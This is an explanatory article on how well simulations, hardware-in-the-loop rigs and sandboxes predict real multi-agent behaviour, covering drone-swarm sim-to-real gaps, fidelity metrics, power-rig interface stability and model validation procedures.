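# How well simulated and sandboxed environments predict the emergent behaviour of multi-agent systems

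## What are simulation, emulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing and sandboxing, and what does fidelity mean?

A simulated or sandboxed environment is a stand-in for the place where a machine or program will eventually work. Engineers use them to test flight controls, power equipment, robots and software agents, because mistakes there do little harm and testers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they need. The practice is long established for single machines, but it becomes harder when several machines or programs interact, because the group may do things that no member does alone.

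An agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. Emergent behaviour is a group-wide pattern that arises from the agents' interactions and that nobody programmed into any single agent. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on drone computing, reserves the word "swarm" for a tightly coupled multi-agent system in which many simple agents produce flocking or other patterns through local interactions.

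### Ten drones, in software and in the air

*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2014) describes ten quadcopters that flew outdoors in formation (a grid, a rotating ring or a straight line) with no central computer. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity by radio and worked out its own course from the messages of drones within range, typically 50 to 100 metres. Before flying, the team ran the flocking rules in a simulation that included radio delay, GPS error, random disturbance and limited radio range.

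Each drone flew smoothly alone because it responded slowly and without overshoot. But about 1.5 seconds passed between a command and the resulting motion, and drones that repel one another at close range and react late can set the whole flock swinging, much as slow-reacting drivers produce traffic jams with no visible cause. To avoid this emergent behaviour, the team used the simulation to find rules that stayed stable under delay, then used them on the real drones. In flight, the distance between nearest neighbours had a standard deviation as small as 1 metre over periods of one to ten minutes.

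In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) ran the same swarm controller in simulation and on ten 500-gram drones, which they flew near Bordeaux in April 2025. Each drone steered in response to its two most influential neighbours, and a setting called the alignment gain determined how strongly it turned to match their headings. At a low gain the drones milled about in a loose cloud, and at a high gain they travelled as a school, all pointing the same way.

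Both patterns appeared in simulation and in real flight, but the swarm changed from one to the other at different gains. The simulated swarm was in transition at gains between 0.05 and 0.075, and its alignment levelled off at 0.1. The real swarm was in transition between 0.1 and 0.2. An operator who chose 0.1 from the simulation, expecting an orderly school, would have put the real drones at the edge of the range where their headings fluctuate most. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of a drone's motion, and the extra scatter in the field data to radio delay, transmission errors and wind, which were all absent from the simulation. The limits of the real transition range are approximate, because the team ran 100 five-minute simulations at each gain but could fly only a few short passes.

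A group test can thus examine a pattern (whether the drones school or mill about), a threshold (the gain at which the change comes) or a failure rate (how often two drones come dangerously close). Each needs a number computed over the whole group. Verdoucq and colleagues used polarization (how well the headings agree), dispersion (how far the group spreads out) and the smallest distance between any two drones. The simulation reproduced the pattern but put the threshold in the wrong place. The field values for the smallest distance, the measure most closely related to collision risk, fell within the simulated range but were too noisy to show a trend.

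It also matters which part of a flight testers score. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) reports cohesion, separation and alignment for small quadcopters in both simulated and real flights, but only during steady flight, excluding take-off and landing. Any agreement between the simulated and real results therefore doesn't show how well the simulation predicts the start and end of a mission.

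### From equations to the open air

Engineers seldom jump straight from a model to a field. They replace the modelled parts with real ones in stages.

| Test | What is real | What is modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Model only (model-in-the-loop) | Nothing; the control rule exists as equations | Controller, sensors, vehicle, radio, weather |
| Software-in-the-loop | The control code | The circuit board that will run it, sensors, vehicle, surroundings, often time itself |
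| Controller hardware-in-the-loop | The code and its board, with their inputs and outputs | Sensor readings, vehicle, surroundings |
| Power hardware-in-the-loop | A device that exchanges real power or force with the rig | The rest of the system around that device |
| Field trial | The agents and their surroundings | Nothing, though testers choose the site, the weather and the limits |

Model-only tests cost little enough to cover groups that would be too expensive to fly. Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated 100 drones with a one-second radio delay and found that flocks were stable as long as the radio range exceeded about three times the preferred spacing. They showed this only in simulation, since their real flights used no more than ten drones.

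In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual control code runs on an ordinary computer. PX4's *Simulation*, part of the manual for a widely used drone autopilot, describes flight code steering a computer-modelled vehicle. One simulator that PX4 supports advances in lockstep with the code, each waiting for the other, so the same run always gives the same result. This makes faults easy to reproduce, but it also removes the timing variations of real hardware, so faults that depend on them may never appear. The Bordeaux simulation was a test of this type, because the swarm controller sent its commands to a flight model instead of to drones. The model was one equation, τ·dx/dt + x = x_d, in which a drone's position x approaches the commanded position x_d at a rate set by the time constant τ. The team fitted τ to real flights and obtained 1.119 seconds.

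In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real hardware exchanges signals in real time with a simulation of everything else. Most commonly, the hardware is the controller and the simulation covers the plant, meaning the system being controlled. According to IEEE's explainer *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation*, the simulating computer must typically finish each step within 0.1 to 1 millisecond in automotive and aerospace work, or it adds a delay that the real plant would not have. Converter boards turn the simulated state into voltages and digital messages, which the controller reads as if they came from sensors. Testers can then fake a broken wire or an implausible sensor value and record every signal. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* notes that running on the real flight controller exercises more of the flight code than a desktop test and can expose problems that a desktop test misses.

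Such rigs usually hold one controller, but they can hold a small group. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) describes a setup with four simulator units. Each unit reproduced one drone's motion and flight controller, and was connected to the same model of computer that the real drones carried. This let the mission software of four drones interact before any of them flew.

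Controller tests involve no real power. They cover control and protection equipment and its low-voltage connections, as Pourramezan explains in *importance of in the loop testing for model validation*. In power hardware-in-the-loop testing, an amplifier turns a simulated voltage into a real one, a device such as an inverter draws real current from it, and a measurement of that current goes back into the simulation. Mechanical rigs work the same way, using motors and force. The amplifier and sensors are part of the loop and can distort it, so engineers measure the rig's transparency, the degree to which it behaves as if its real and simulated parts were joined directly. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Simulation-Based Testing of Electric Power Apparatus* (2025) sets out how to assess the stability, accuracy and sensitivity of such set-ups.

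Even a field trial differs from deployment. The Bordeaux drones flew in a virtual arena 50 metres across, while a ground station corrected their GPS to an accuracy of about 10 centimetres and relayed their commands. A swarm that carried its controllers on board would have had different delays.

Each stage makes the individual agent more realistic, but not necessarily the group. A rig with one real controller and nine modelled neighbours still depends on the model for nearly all the interaction. There is still a case for using the later stages, because better simulator physics may not close the whole reality gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in the real system. Research on drones has mostly traced this gap to aerodynamics that simulators leave out. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), which presents a framework for simulating and deploying drones, argues that part of the gap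 comes from poor integration, with performance dropping and information being lost where separately built software and hardware meet.

### Emulation, and two meanings of "sandbox"

People run a simulation to see how a system would behave. An emulation has the narrower purpose of reproducing a component's behaviour at its interface, so that the real parts connected to it can run unchanged. The four units in the monitoring experiment simulated a drone's motion and also emulated its flight controller for the attached computer. An emulator can be crude inside as long as it sends the right signals at the right time, while a simulation can have excellent physics but nowhere to plug in a real part. Emulation can also replace the hardware in a rig. Nandanoori, Arthur-Durett and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-driven approach to Determining the Fidelity in the Hardware-in-the-loop Systems*, connected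 a simulated power network to virtual versions of the relays that protect such networks from faults.

"Sandbox" has two meanings. In computer security, it means an isolated environment where agents can act without reaching a live system. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a realistic rehearsal in a virtual environment that imitates the intended deployment and controls what the agents perceive, including the flow of time. They tried their method on a simulated drone formation, but by "real world" they mean the platform on which the software finally runs, physical or not, so their usage also fits agents that handle only files or messages.

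Isolation and realism vary independently. A sealed computer running toy tasks is isolated but unrealistic. The Bordeaux flights were as realistic as a test can be, yet a geofence (a software limit on where the drones could go) contained them. Isolation limits the damage during a test, but predictions about what happens afterwards depend on how realistic the test was.

### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the usual word for how realistic a simulation is. *Fidelity and Validity* (Hughes and Rolek, 2003) gives a 1999 definition from a study group of the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, which sets standards for connecting simulations. The group defined fidelity as how far a simulation "reproduces the state and behavior of a real world object", or someone's perception of one, or a chosen standard, "in a measurable or perceivable manner". It added that anyone describing fidelity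 should generally say which measures, standards or perceptions they used.

A simulation is compared with what specialists call a referent. Roza (2005), in *Simulation Fidelity Theory and Practice*, points out that the referent can only be an imperfect description of reality. At Bordeaux the referent was a flight log with one entry per second, which was too coarse for the group measures, so the team had to reconstruct the positions and velocities between entries.

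A more detailed model doesn't necessarily have higher fidelity. Adding landing gear to an aircraft model makes it more detailed, but doesn't make its engines behave more like real ones. Simulators also differ in what they reproduce well, so calling one "high fidelity" doesn't specify whether its images or its airflow are accurate. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, rates AirSim as superior in visual realism but too demanding of computing power for training large swarms. For training flight control, it prefers Gym-pybullet-drones because of its balance of speed and aerodynamics.

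Verification and validation are also separate checks. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as determining that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. The user has to state that use by specifying the class of problem, how the simulation will be applied and what outputs it will give. For the Bordeaux simulation, verification would mean confirming that the program solves its one equation correctly. The program could pass that check and still put the threshold in the wrong place. Its validity depends on the use, because it was accurate enough to show that alignment alone can switch a swarm between two patterns, but not to choose a gain near 0.1.

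Hughes and Rolek write that people can measure fidelity but have to judge validity, and that neither guarantees the other. A crude model of some part is good enough if that part hardly affects the outcome under study. A high-fidelity simulator can also be unsuitable for a particular use. Roza gives the example of a Boeing 747 simulator that has the top rating for pilot training but may be unfit for research on how the aircraft handles.

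A worked score shows how much a single word such as "high" conceals. Weeks, Jones and Key (2022), in *Constructing a Metric for Fidelity in Model Validation*, multiply two factors, each equal to 1 for a perfect match:

- accuracy = exp[−½((m − r)/s_r)²], where m and r are the averages of the model and the referent
- variability = exp[−(s_m − s_r)²/(s_m·s_r)], where s_m and s_r are their spreads, adjusted for limited precision

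In their invented example of a missile's flight time, the model and the missile both average 20 minutes, but the score is only 0.43 because the model's times have a spread of 8.0 minutes and the missile's have a spread of 3.3. A model whose average is off by five minutes gets an accuracy factor of 0.06 if the real flights have a spread of 2.1 minutes, and 0.32 if they have a spread of 3.3. The same error thus counts for less when the real system is noisier. That is reasonable for a missile's flight time but awkward for a swarm. A swarm's headings fluctuate most around the transition, so errors would reduce the accuracy factor least near the threshold a tester wants to locate.

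Specialists disagree on whether the definition should include purpose. Roza argues that it should not, because a new use does not make a simulation more or less realistic. In the Georgia Tech Research Institute's article *Evaluating fidelity of a simulation*, a researcher named Bush argues that nobody can rate a system's fidelity without looking at the tasks it has to support. The two views are largely compatible. The size of an error in the threshold is the same for every use of the simulation, but whether the threshold was worth measuring and how large an error is tolerable depend on the intended use. Nandanoori and colleagues, working on the interface between simulator and hardware, accordingly aim for statements of the form "X amount of fidelity for a Y use case".

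Combining models puts each of them to a new use. Roza describes a project that linked existing ship simulations to study how several ships would jointly defend against an air attack. The model of the data link between the ships was good, but some of the radar models left out environmental conditions that limit detection. As a result, some ships detected the target while others did not, and the ships exchanged contradictory reports that the real systems would not have produced. Each radar model had been acceptable for its original purpose, but the mismatch between them caused the problem.

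## How is a hardware-in-the-loop rig checked for errors of its own?

A power hardware-in-the-loop rig connects a device such as an inverter to a simulated grid through an amplifier and sensors, instead of the cable used in the real installation. If the inverter starts to oscillate during a test, the cause may be the inverter, the simulated grid or the equipment that joins them. Engineers check the joining equipment, called the interface or coupling, separately.

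Most of a rig's own errors come from delay. *Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Modeling and Stability Analysis* (Ashrafidehkordi, 2026) gives an example in which the simulator works in steps of 50 microseconds and adds one step of delay each way. The two signal converters and the sensor add 3 microseconds each and the amplifier adds 1.5, for a total delay of 110.5 microseconds. A delay shifts a wave by 360 degrees × frequency × delay, so the shift here is only about 2 degrees at the European mains frequency of 50 Hz but about 40 degrees at 1,000 Hz.

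An ideal interface would pass every signal at its original size, at all frequencies and with no delay. *Interfacing Issues in Real-Time Digital Simulators* (Ren, Sloderbeck and colleagues, 2011), a paper by an IEEE task force, concludes that nobody can build or afford one, so every rig has some error. *A Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Real-Time Power Hardware-in-the-Loop (PHIL) Systems* (Lauss, Feng and colleagues) lists disturbances that interfaces also add, including constant offsets in the sensors, rounding in the converters, measurement noise and ripple from amplifiers that work by fast switching.

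Controller rigs need no power amplifier, but they can have timing errors. A controller for power electronics can send on-off pulses at any point during a time step, while the simulator processes them only at the end of the step. At a switching frequency of 10 kHz, one cycle lasts 100 microseconds, so a 5-microsecond step can misplace the edge of a pulse by up to 5 per cent of a cycle. Simulators can correct for this by recording when each pulse arrived and interpolating.

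### A score for the coupling

*Two-port network modelling for hardware-in-the-loop simulators* (Bacic, 2007) proposed describing rigs with two-port networks, a standard tool of circuit theory. A two-port is a box with two pairs of terminals. In a rig, one pair connects to the hardware and the other to the simulation, and each pair carries two quantities, such as voltage and current or force and speed. Equations relate the four quantities. If the coupling is perfect, the voltage is the same on both sides and so is the current.

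Bacic also connected rigs with teleoperation, in which a person moves a handle, a distant robot arm copies the movement, and the handle pushes back with the force that the arm meets. Such a system is transparent if the operator feels the distant object as if touching it. A rig is transparent in the same sense, with the hardware in the operator's place.

MacDiarmid and Bacic used the two-port view to study the accuracy of a whole rig, which requires models of the hardware and the simulated system as well as the coupling. *Determining the Fidelity of Hardware-In-the-Loop Simulation Coupling Systems* (Koehler, Mayer and Herkersdorf, 2008) pointed out that this approach excluded digital systems and control hardware, and proposed modelling the coupling alone.

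Their starting point is the coupling's transfer function, a formula for how it changes a signal at each frequency. They write it as a fraction, h(s) = y(s)/x(s), where y and x are polynomials in the frequency variable s. A perfect coupling changes nothing, so h(s) = 1 and the two polynomials have the same coefficients. For an imperfect coupling, Koehler and colleagues measure how far apart the coefficients are:

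- transparency distance: tr = √[w₀(a₀ − b₀)² + w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + … + w_m(a_m − b_m)²]
- fidelity = 1/(1 + tr)

Here the a's are the coefficients of the denominator x, the b's are those of the numerator y, and the w's are weights (1, 3, 6 and 10 in the paper's examples). The paper calls tr "transparency", which is confusing because a perfectly transparent coupling has tr = 0. If a rig carries several signals, the calculation also counts leakage from one channel into another.

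Their example is a rig for testing a heat sensor. The simulation produces a temperature, and a heating element in a pipe has to turn it into real warm air for a sensor 0.1 metres downstream. At an air speed of 1 metre per second, the air takes 0.1 seconds to reach the sensor. The steel heating element adds a lag of under 4 milliseconds. After replacing the pure delay with a short polynomial, Koehler and colleagues obtain

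h(s) = 1/(1 + 0.10365s + 0.00537s² + 0.00002s³)

The numerator is 1, so the constant terms match and the remaining coefficients are all error:

tr = √(3 × 0.10365² + 6 × 0.00537² + 10 × 0.00002²) ≈ 0.180

fidelity = 1/1.180 ≈ 0.847

At 10 metres per second the air arrives in a hundredth of a second and the fidelity rises to 0.982. Changing the heating element makes little difference, with a fidelity of 0.848 for copper and 0.843 for aluminium. A designer choosing between a faster fan and a better heating element should buy the fan, which is not obvious without a model of the coupling.

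However, the number 0.847 has no meaning outside this comparison, because it depends on the unit of time. Koehler and colleagues did the calculation "without units", but 0.10365 is in seconds and 0.00537 is in seconds squared. The same heater would have scored 0.997 if they had measured time in minutes, and about 0.00002 in milliseconds.

Changing the unit of time can even reverse a ranking. Suppose coupling A has the transfer function 1/(1 + 0.1s) and coupling B has 1/(1 + 0.05s + 0.05s²). In seconds, A scores 0.852 and B scores 0.870, so B looks better. In milliseconds, A looks better, with a score of 0.006 against 0.000008 for B. Engineers can use the score to rank designs only if they use the same units throughout. A sensible unit of time would be the duration of the fastest change that the test has to reproduce.

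### When the loop goes wrong

Koehler's score describes the coupling on its own, but in use the coupling is part of a loop. An error in the amplifier's voltage changes the hardware's current, which changes the simulated voltage, which goes back to the amplifier. Ren and colleagues object that measures of transparency don't account for this feedback, and that a highly transparent interface can still give large errors.

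One demonstration of the loop's effect used a very simple circuit, a voltage divider, split between a simulator and real hardware. The amplifier was good, with a delay of 5 microseconds and random noise of 0.5 per cent. When the rig sent a measured voltage back to the simulator, the simulated voltage had a large constant offset and a phase shift. When it sent back the measured current instead, with the same amplifier, the result closely matched the original circuit.

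The arrangement that sends current back is the ideal transformer method, the most widely used way of joining the two sides. In its voltage form it repeats four steps:

1. The simulator calculates the voltage at the point where the device joins the grid.
2. The amplifier applies this voltage to the device.
3. A sensor measures the current that the device draws.
4. The simulator draws the same current from the simulated grid and calculates a new voltage.

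In a real circuit, voltage and current adjust to each other continuously. On the rig, each new voltage depends on a current from the previous exchange. A circuit with only a battery and two resistors shows what can follow. Suppose the simulator contains a 12-volt battery with a source resistance R_s, and the hardware is a resistor R_h. If the amplifier's voltage is v, the hardware draws a current of v/R_h, and the simulator's next voltage is

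v_next = 12 − (R_s/R_h) × v

The correct voltage is 12 × R_h/(R_s + R_h). Subtracting it from both sides shows that each exchange multiplies the error by −(R_s/R_h). In the table, both rigs start at 12 volts with no current flowing.

| Exchange | Voltage with R_s = 2 ohms, R_h = 4 ohms | Voltage with R_s = 4 ohms, R_h = 2 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | −12 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −60 |
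| 4 | 8.25 | 132 |
| Correct value | 8 | 4 |

With 2 ohms simulated and 4 ohms real, the error halves each time and the voltage settles, but swapping the resistances makes the error double each time. Neither real circuit can oscillate, because each contains only a battery and two resistors. The two rigs have the same coupling, so Koehler's score would be the same for both.

Each exchange takes 110.5 microseconds, so the error grows a thousandfold in about a millisecond. In practice the amplifier reaches its limit before the error grows that large. Ren and colleagues recommend both fixed limits in the amplifier and adjustable ones in the simulation, because a runaway loop can destroy the hardware under test.

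A stable loop can still amplify the rig's own noise. Lauss and colleagues show that the loop multiplies a disturbance by 1/(1 + F), where F is the change a signal undergoes on one trip round the loop. In the resistor example, F has size R_s/R_h, and the delay makes it negative at some frequencies. At the worst frequency, the loop can therefore double the noise if R_s/R_h is 0.5, or multiply it by ten if the ratio is 0.9. A stable rig may thus be too noisy to show small effects in the device.

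Most devices are not plain resistors, so engineers usually extend the rule by comparing impedances, which measure opposition to alternating current. They expect the voltage form to be stable if the simulated impedance is smaller than the hardware's. Guillo-Sansano, Syed and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessment and Development of Stability Enhancing Methods for Dynamically Changing Power Hardware-in-the-Loop* that this extended rule works only for purely resistive circuits.

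A safeguard against instability can itself disturb the rig. One interface, designed to remain stable when the device changed during a test, measured the impedance ratio and switched between the voltage form and a current form, in which the amplifier supplies current and the sensor returns voltage. It worked in a simulated trial with resistors. In a trial with coils on both sides, the voltage form remained stable even after the simulated impedance had become the larger of the two, but the interface switched anyway. The switch caused a large transient that pushed the measured ratio back over the limit, so the interface switched back, and the cycle repeated.

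Guillo-Sansano and colleagues then derived conditions for the voltage form with a resistor and a coil in series on each side. In these, L is the inductance of a coil, the subscripts s and h stand for the simulated and hardware sides, and T_d is the delay:

- L_h > L_s
- R_s < R_h + 2(L_h + L_s)/T_d

In the trial, the simulated side had 0.5 ohms and 0.5 millihenries, and the hardware had 1 millihenry and a resistance that fell from 1 to 0.1 ohms. With a delay of 100 microseconds, the simulated resistance could rise to about 30 ohms and still meet the resistance condition, so stability depended on the inductances. A coil's impedance grows with frequency, so at high frequencies, where delay does most harm, the ratio of the impedances is close to the ratio of the inductances. A check at mains frequency can therefore pass an unstable rig or fail a stable one.

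### Trading accuracy for stability

When the ideal transformer method is unstable for the circuit they want to test, engineers can use several alternatives. All of them change the loop, and most add something the real system does not contain.

| Method | Change to the loop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the measured current | Weakens the high frequencies at which the loop would become unstable | Distorts the same frequencies in the result |
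| Current form of the ideal transformer method | The amplifier supplies current and the sensor returns voltage | For resistors, unstable where the voltage form is stable |
| Partial circuit duplication | Puts a linking impedance on both sides | The rig tests a circuit with an extra part |
| Damping impedance method | Adds a copy of the hardware's impedance to the simulation | The copy has to match the hardware, which may change during the test |
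| Transmission line method | Treats the delay as the travel time along a power line | Needs a resistor at the amplifier, which wastes power |
| First-order prediction | Predicts the device's response from its latest readings | Sensitive to noise and poor with nonlinear devices |

Partial circuit duplication can make a rig stable but less accurate. In the unstable example, with 4 ohms simulated and 2 ohms real, a linking resistance of 1 ohm reduces the size of the multiplier from 2 to (4 × 2)/(5 × 3), or about 0.53, so the rig settles. But it settles at 1.71 amperes, the current of a 7-ohm circuit, which is 14 per cent below the 2 amperes that the real 6-ohm circuit would carry.

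The damping impedance method has no such error if its copy of the hardware's impedance is exact, because the loop then has nothing to amplify. In practice, the hardware's impedance drifts as it warms up. Guillo-Sansano and colleagues simulated a device whose resistance fell from 30 ohms to 0.1 ohms, and the method produced a large transient during the change. It handled a rising resistance well.

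Ashrafidehkordi compared the methods on one circuit, without a filter. The simulated side had 1.25 ohms and 6.25 millihenries, and the hardware had 0.5 ohms and 5 millihenries. The voltage form of the ideal transformer method was unstable, as the inductance condition predicts. First-order prediction was also unstable, and the other four methods were stable. The current form came closest to the directly joined circuit, followed by the transmission line method. This ranking applies only to that circuit, since a different ratio of inductances could make the current form unstable.

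According to Ren and colleagues, the Central Research Institute of the Electric Power Industry in Japan wanted to connect a digital simulator to an existing 3.3-kilovolt model grid with real rotating machines. At that scale, the standard circuit for the transmission line method would have lost 50 kilowatts in its resistor. The laboratory cut the loss to 1 kilowatt by putting a coil alongside the resistor and correcting for the coil in the control. It then ran the same short-circuit test twice, once with two of the four generators in the digital simulator and once with all the generators in the physical model, and the results agreed. Few laboratories can run this check, because it requires physical versions of the parts that the simulation is meant to replace.

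Filters are simpler and very common, but a filter that stabilises the rig may also suppress an oscillation that the device and the real grid would have produced together. The device would then pass its test on the rig and fail in the field.

### Accuracy and transparency

Engineers who work on power rigs call a rig accurate if the hardware's voltage and current match those in the simulation. They call it transparent if both sides also match the circuit that would result from connecting the device directly to the grid. An accurate rig may not be transparent, because its two sides can match each other but differ from the directly connected circuit.

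In the stable resistor example, the correct values are 8 volts and 2 amperes. If the cable between the amplifier and the hardware adds 1 ohm that nobody has accounted for, the loop settles at 8.6 volts and 1.7 amperes. Both values are wrong, but the rig is still perfectly accurate in the narrow sense because the simulator and the amplifier's terminals show the same values.

*PHIL Interface Evaluation in Data Center Application* (Dadkhah, Qi and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case. The three work for RTDS Technologies, which makes real-time simulators. They wanted to know which interface would suit tests of data-centre power supplies, whose demand swings as processors training AI models alternate between computing and exchanging data. They simulated the entire rig, including the power supply, the grid and the interface. This let them run the same system without an interface and use the result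 as a reference.

Under a constant load, the voltages on the two sides of the ideal transformer interface matched closely, but the active power differed from the reference by 3.86 per cent of the system's rating, mainly because of a 0.2-ohm resistor in the amplifier. With a load that imitated the swings of AI training, the error at any one frequency was at most 1.57 per cent. The team judged this accurate enough for studying slow power swings.

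They then simulated a short circuit to ground lasting a tenth of a second. The ideal transformer interface produced oscillation and a high voltage spike that were absent from the reference. A more elaborate interface, which uses a model of the device's input stage to compensate for the delay, matched the reference. An engineer who saw only the ideal transformer result might have redesigned a sound power supply. With that interface, the rig was adequate for steady-state tests but misleading for the fault, and its steady-state error did not reveal the problem. Ashrafidehkordi notes that specialists still disagree about how to reproduce faults on power rigs.

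In *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching*, Eid, Meagher and colleagues (2025) tried to design an interface for transparency from the start. Their method takes the directly joined circuit as the ideal and looks for a controller that keeps four errors small, namely the differences from that ideal in voltage and current on each side of the interface. It uses H∞ control, which minimises the worst amplification from input to error at any frequency. They set tolerances of 6 volts and 0.5 amperes for frequencies up to 1 kHz.

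The test rig connected a simulated 120-volt, 60 Hz household supply to a group of real electric heaters with a resistance of 24 ohms. The team varied the short-circuit ratio, which measures the grid's strength relative to the device. At a high ratio, the grid has a low impedance and its voltage hardly changes when the device draws current. At a low ratio, the simulated impedance is large compared with the heaters', which destabilises the voltage form of the ideal transformer method.

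For comparison, they ran a commercial interface based on that method, with a filter on the current. At ratios of 200 and 5, the two interfaces were about equally accurate. At 2, the commercial interface became much less accurate, and at 1 and 0.1 it was unstable. The new interface was stable and acceptably accurate at all five ratios.

The comparison has several limits. Eid and colleagues designed their interface for a ratio of 1, at which the conventional interface already fails. They did not design for robustness, so they do not attribute the wider stable range to the method itself. Their measurements confirm accuracy by comparing one side of the rig with the other, but the evidence for transparency is the design calculation. Heaters are also easy to test. Ashrafidehkordi shows that when the hardware is an inverter, its control system affects both the stability and the accuracy of the rig.

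A more basic difficulty is that Eid and colleagues needed a model of the hardware to describe the directly joined circuit. A 24-ohm heater is easy to model, but laboratories often build a rig because they do not yet know how a device behaves.

### Checking a rig without a reference

*An Effective Method for Evaluating the Accuracy of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* (Ren, Steurer and Baldwin, 2009) proposes predicting the error from the mathematics of the loop, because usually nobody knows in advance what the correct response should be. The 2011 task-force paper explains that the prediction depends on how the signal changes on one trip round the loop and on the amplifier's imperfections. If part of the system is too complicated to model, engineers can put upper and lower limits on its response and calculate the largest possible error. For strongly nonlinear hardware, the limits may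 be too wide for the result to be useful.

Ashrafidehkordi turns such calculations into a procedure. The simulator's time step should be at most a tenth of the fastest change under study, and the amplifier should handle frequencies up to 1.5 times the highest that matters in the model. Before connecting the hardware, engineers calculate whether the loop will be stable, then run it with a model of the device in place of the real one. They connect the hardware with a strong filter at first and weaken the filter step by step. If the predicted error is still too large, they can adjust the filter, change the test, or run it anyway and claim validity only for a limited range of frequencies.

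Another approach is to estimate the interface's behaviour from recordings. Nearly all earlier methods required a mathematical model of the interface, which a laboratory with a complicated network of devices may not have. Nandanoori and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared what their simulator sent with what arrived at the other end.

Their simulated network was a standard test case, a local distribution grid with 123 nodes. They added three diesel generators and six inverters so that it could run disconnected from the main grid. The simulator recorded its own values 2,000 times a second. At the other end were virtual remote terminal units, software versions of the devices that report measurements to a control centre. Recordings of the network traffic gave one value per second. During one run, the load rose to 150 per cent after about 450 seconds and fell to 75 per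 cent after about 750.

The method has four steps:

1. Interpolate the slower recording so that both have the same number of points.
2. Fit a linear model that turns the sent signal into the received one, using a standard technique called subspace identification.
3. Convert the model into a transfer function.
4. Measure the distance between the coefficients of its numerator and denominator, and calculate fidelity as 1/(1 + distance), much as Koehler and colleagues did.

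The voltage at node 100 arrived almost in step with the simulator, while the voltage at node 42 arrived late. In a run where the team changed an inverter's settings, one terminal unit scored close to 1, and another scored lowest because of a similar delay. When the team changed the load instead, the same units scored best and worst, but the order of the others changed. An interface's fidelity therefore varies by unit and by test, and a laboratory has to measure it under the conditions of the test it plans to run. In a test of several devices together, a controller that compares nodes 42 and 100 would combine an old reading with a new one and might react to a difference that never existed in the simulated grid.

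The recordings limit what the score can detect. The receiving end has only one reading per second, so interpolation fills in the other 1,999 points, and a disturbance shorter than a second may not appear in the data. The method can find a delay long enough to show up in such readings, but not the 110-microsecond delay that destabilises a power rig. It also assumes a linear interface. Like Koehler's method, it compares coefficients, so changing the unit of time can change its scores.

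Nandanoori and colleagues measured only the fidelity of the interface, which they distinguish from the fidelity of the whole set-up to a real power system. In the resistor example, a perfect interface would join the 4-ohm device to the simulated 2-ohm source and settle at exactly 8 volts. If the real source has a resistance of 3 ohms, the device will receive 6.9 volts in the field, even though the interface scores 1. A faithful interface passes the simulated grid's errors to the hardware unchanged, and only measurements from the real grid can reveal them.

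## How is the simulated part validated against the physical system?

Engineers validate a simulated grid, vehicle or network by using it to predict measurements that they then take from the real one. The procedure usually has five steps:

1. State what the simulation is for, which quantities matter and how large an error is tolerable.
2. Calibrate the model by adjusting its unknown values until it reproduces one set of measurements.
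3. Fix those values and predict the results of a different test.
4. Run that test on the physical system and compare.
5. Repeat with larger assemblies, from components to subsystems to the whole system.

Validation starts with the model's purpose. According to Robert Sargent's *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2013), a model is valid only under conditions where its error stays within the range its purpose allows. A model meant to answer several questions needs a check for each. Sargent also distinguishes the accuracy of a model's outputs from the soundness of its theory. A drone model that overstates both the motor's thrust and the air's drag may predict the right speed, but its predictions will be wrong when the drone carries a heavier load.

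Engineers need new data in step 3 because calibration makes the error small on the old data, whether or not the model is right. Suppose a robot stops after 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9 metres from speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. The formula d = 0.05v² + 0.55v − 0.2 reproduces all three distances exactly, but a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit any three distances measured at these speeds. When the test is repeated, the robot stops after 0.3, 1.0 and 2.1 metres, so the formula is wrong by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. It also gives a stationary robot a stopping distance of −0.2 metres. If the engineers adjust the formula to fit the second set too, they need a third set to validate it.

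### From components to the whole

*MMRHP* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a miniature driving platform and checks its parts separately. A 1:28 scale car drives around an arena 4.2 metres across, and a simulator moves a virtual car through a virtual town to match. Autoware, an open-source driving program, receives only the virtual car's sensor readings but sends its commands to the real car.

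The team first checked how accurately the platform measures the car's position, using a consumer virtual-reality tracker and a fitted model that corrects its readings. They matched 3,433 tracker readings with readings from laser rangefinders, fitted the correction on 2,746 of these pairs and tested it on the other 687. The root-mean-square error on the test pairs was 10.27 millimetres, compared with 16.85 millimetres for a simpler correction. At this scale, 10.27 millimetres corresponds to about 29 centimetres on a full-size road. The team split the pairs at random, so the test covers new points in the same arena but not a new arena.

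They then measured the delays. Data on the car's position took an average of 36.6 milliseconds to reach the virtual sensors, and commands took 8.6 milliseconds to return, for a total of about 45 milliseconds. Most of the variation came from the simulator, which took longer on some steps than others.

Finally, they tested the car's response to commands and found that its speed changed by 2.11 times the commanded amount. The position check could not have revealed this error, because a tracker can accurately follow a badly calibrated car.

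These checks cover the instruments and the small car. Li and colleagues did not compare the small car with a full-size one, and they name its simplified dynamics as a main limitation. Readers can therefore use their numbers to judge how far to trust a measurement made on the platform, but not to predict how a full-size car would behave.

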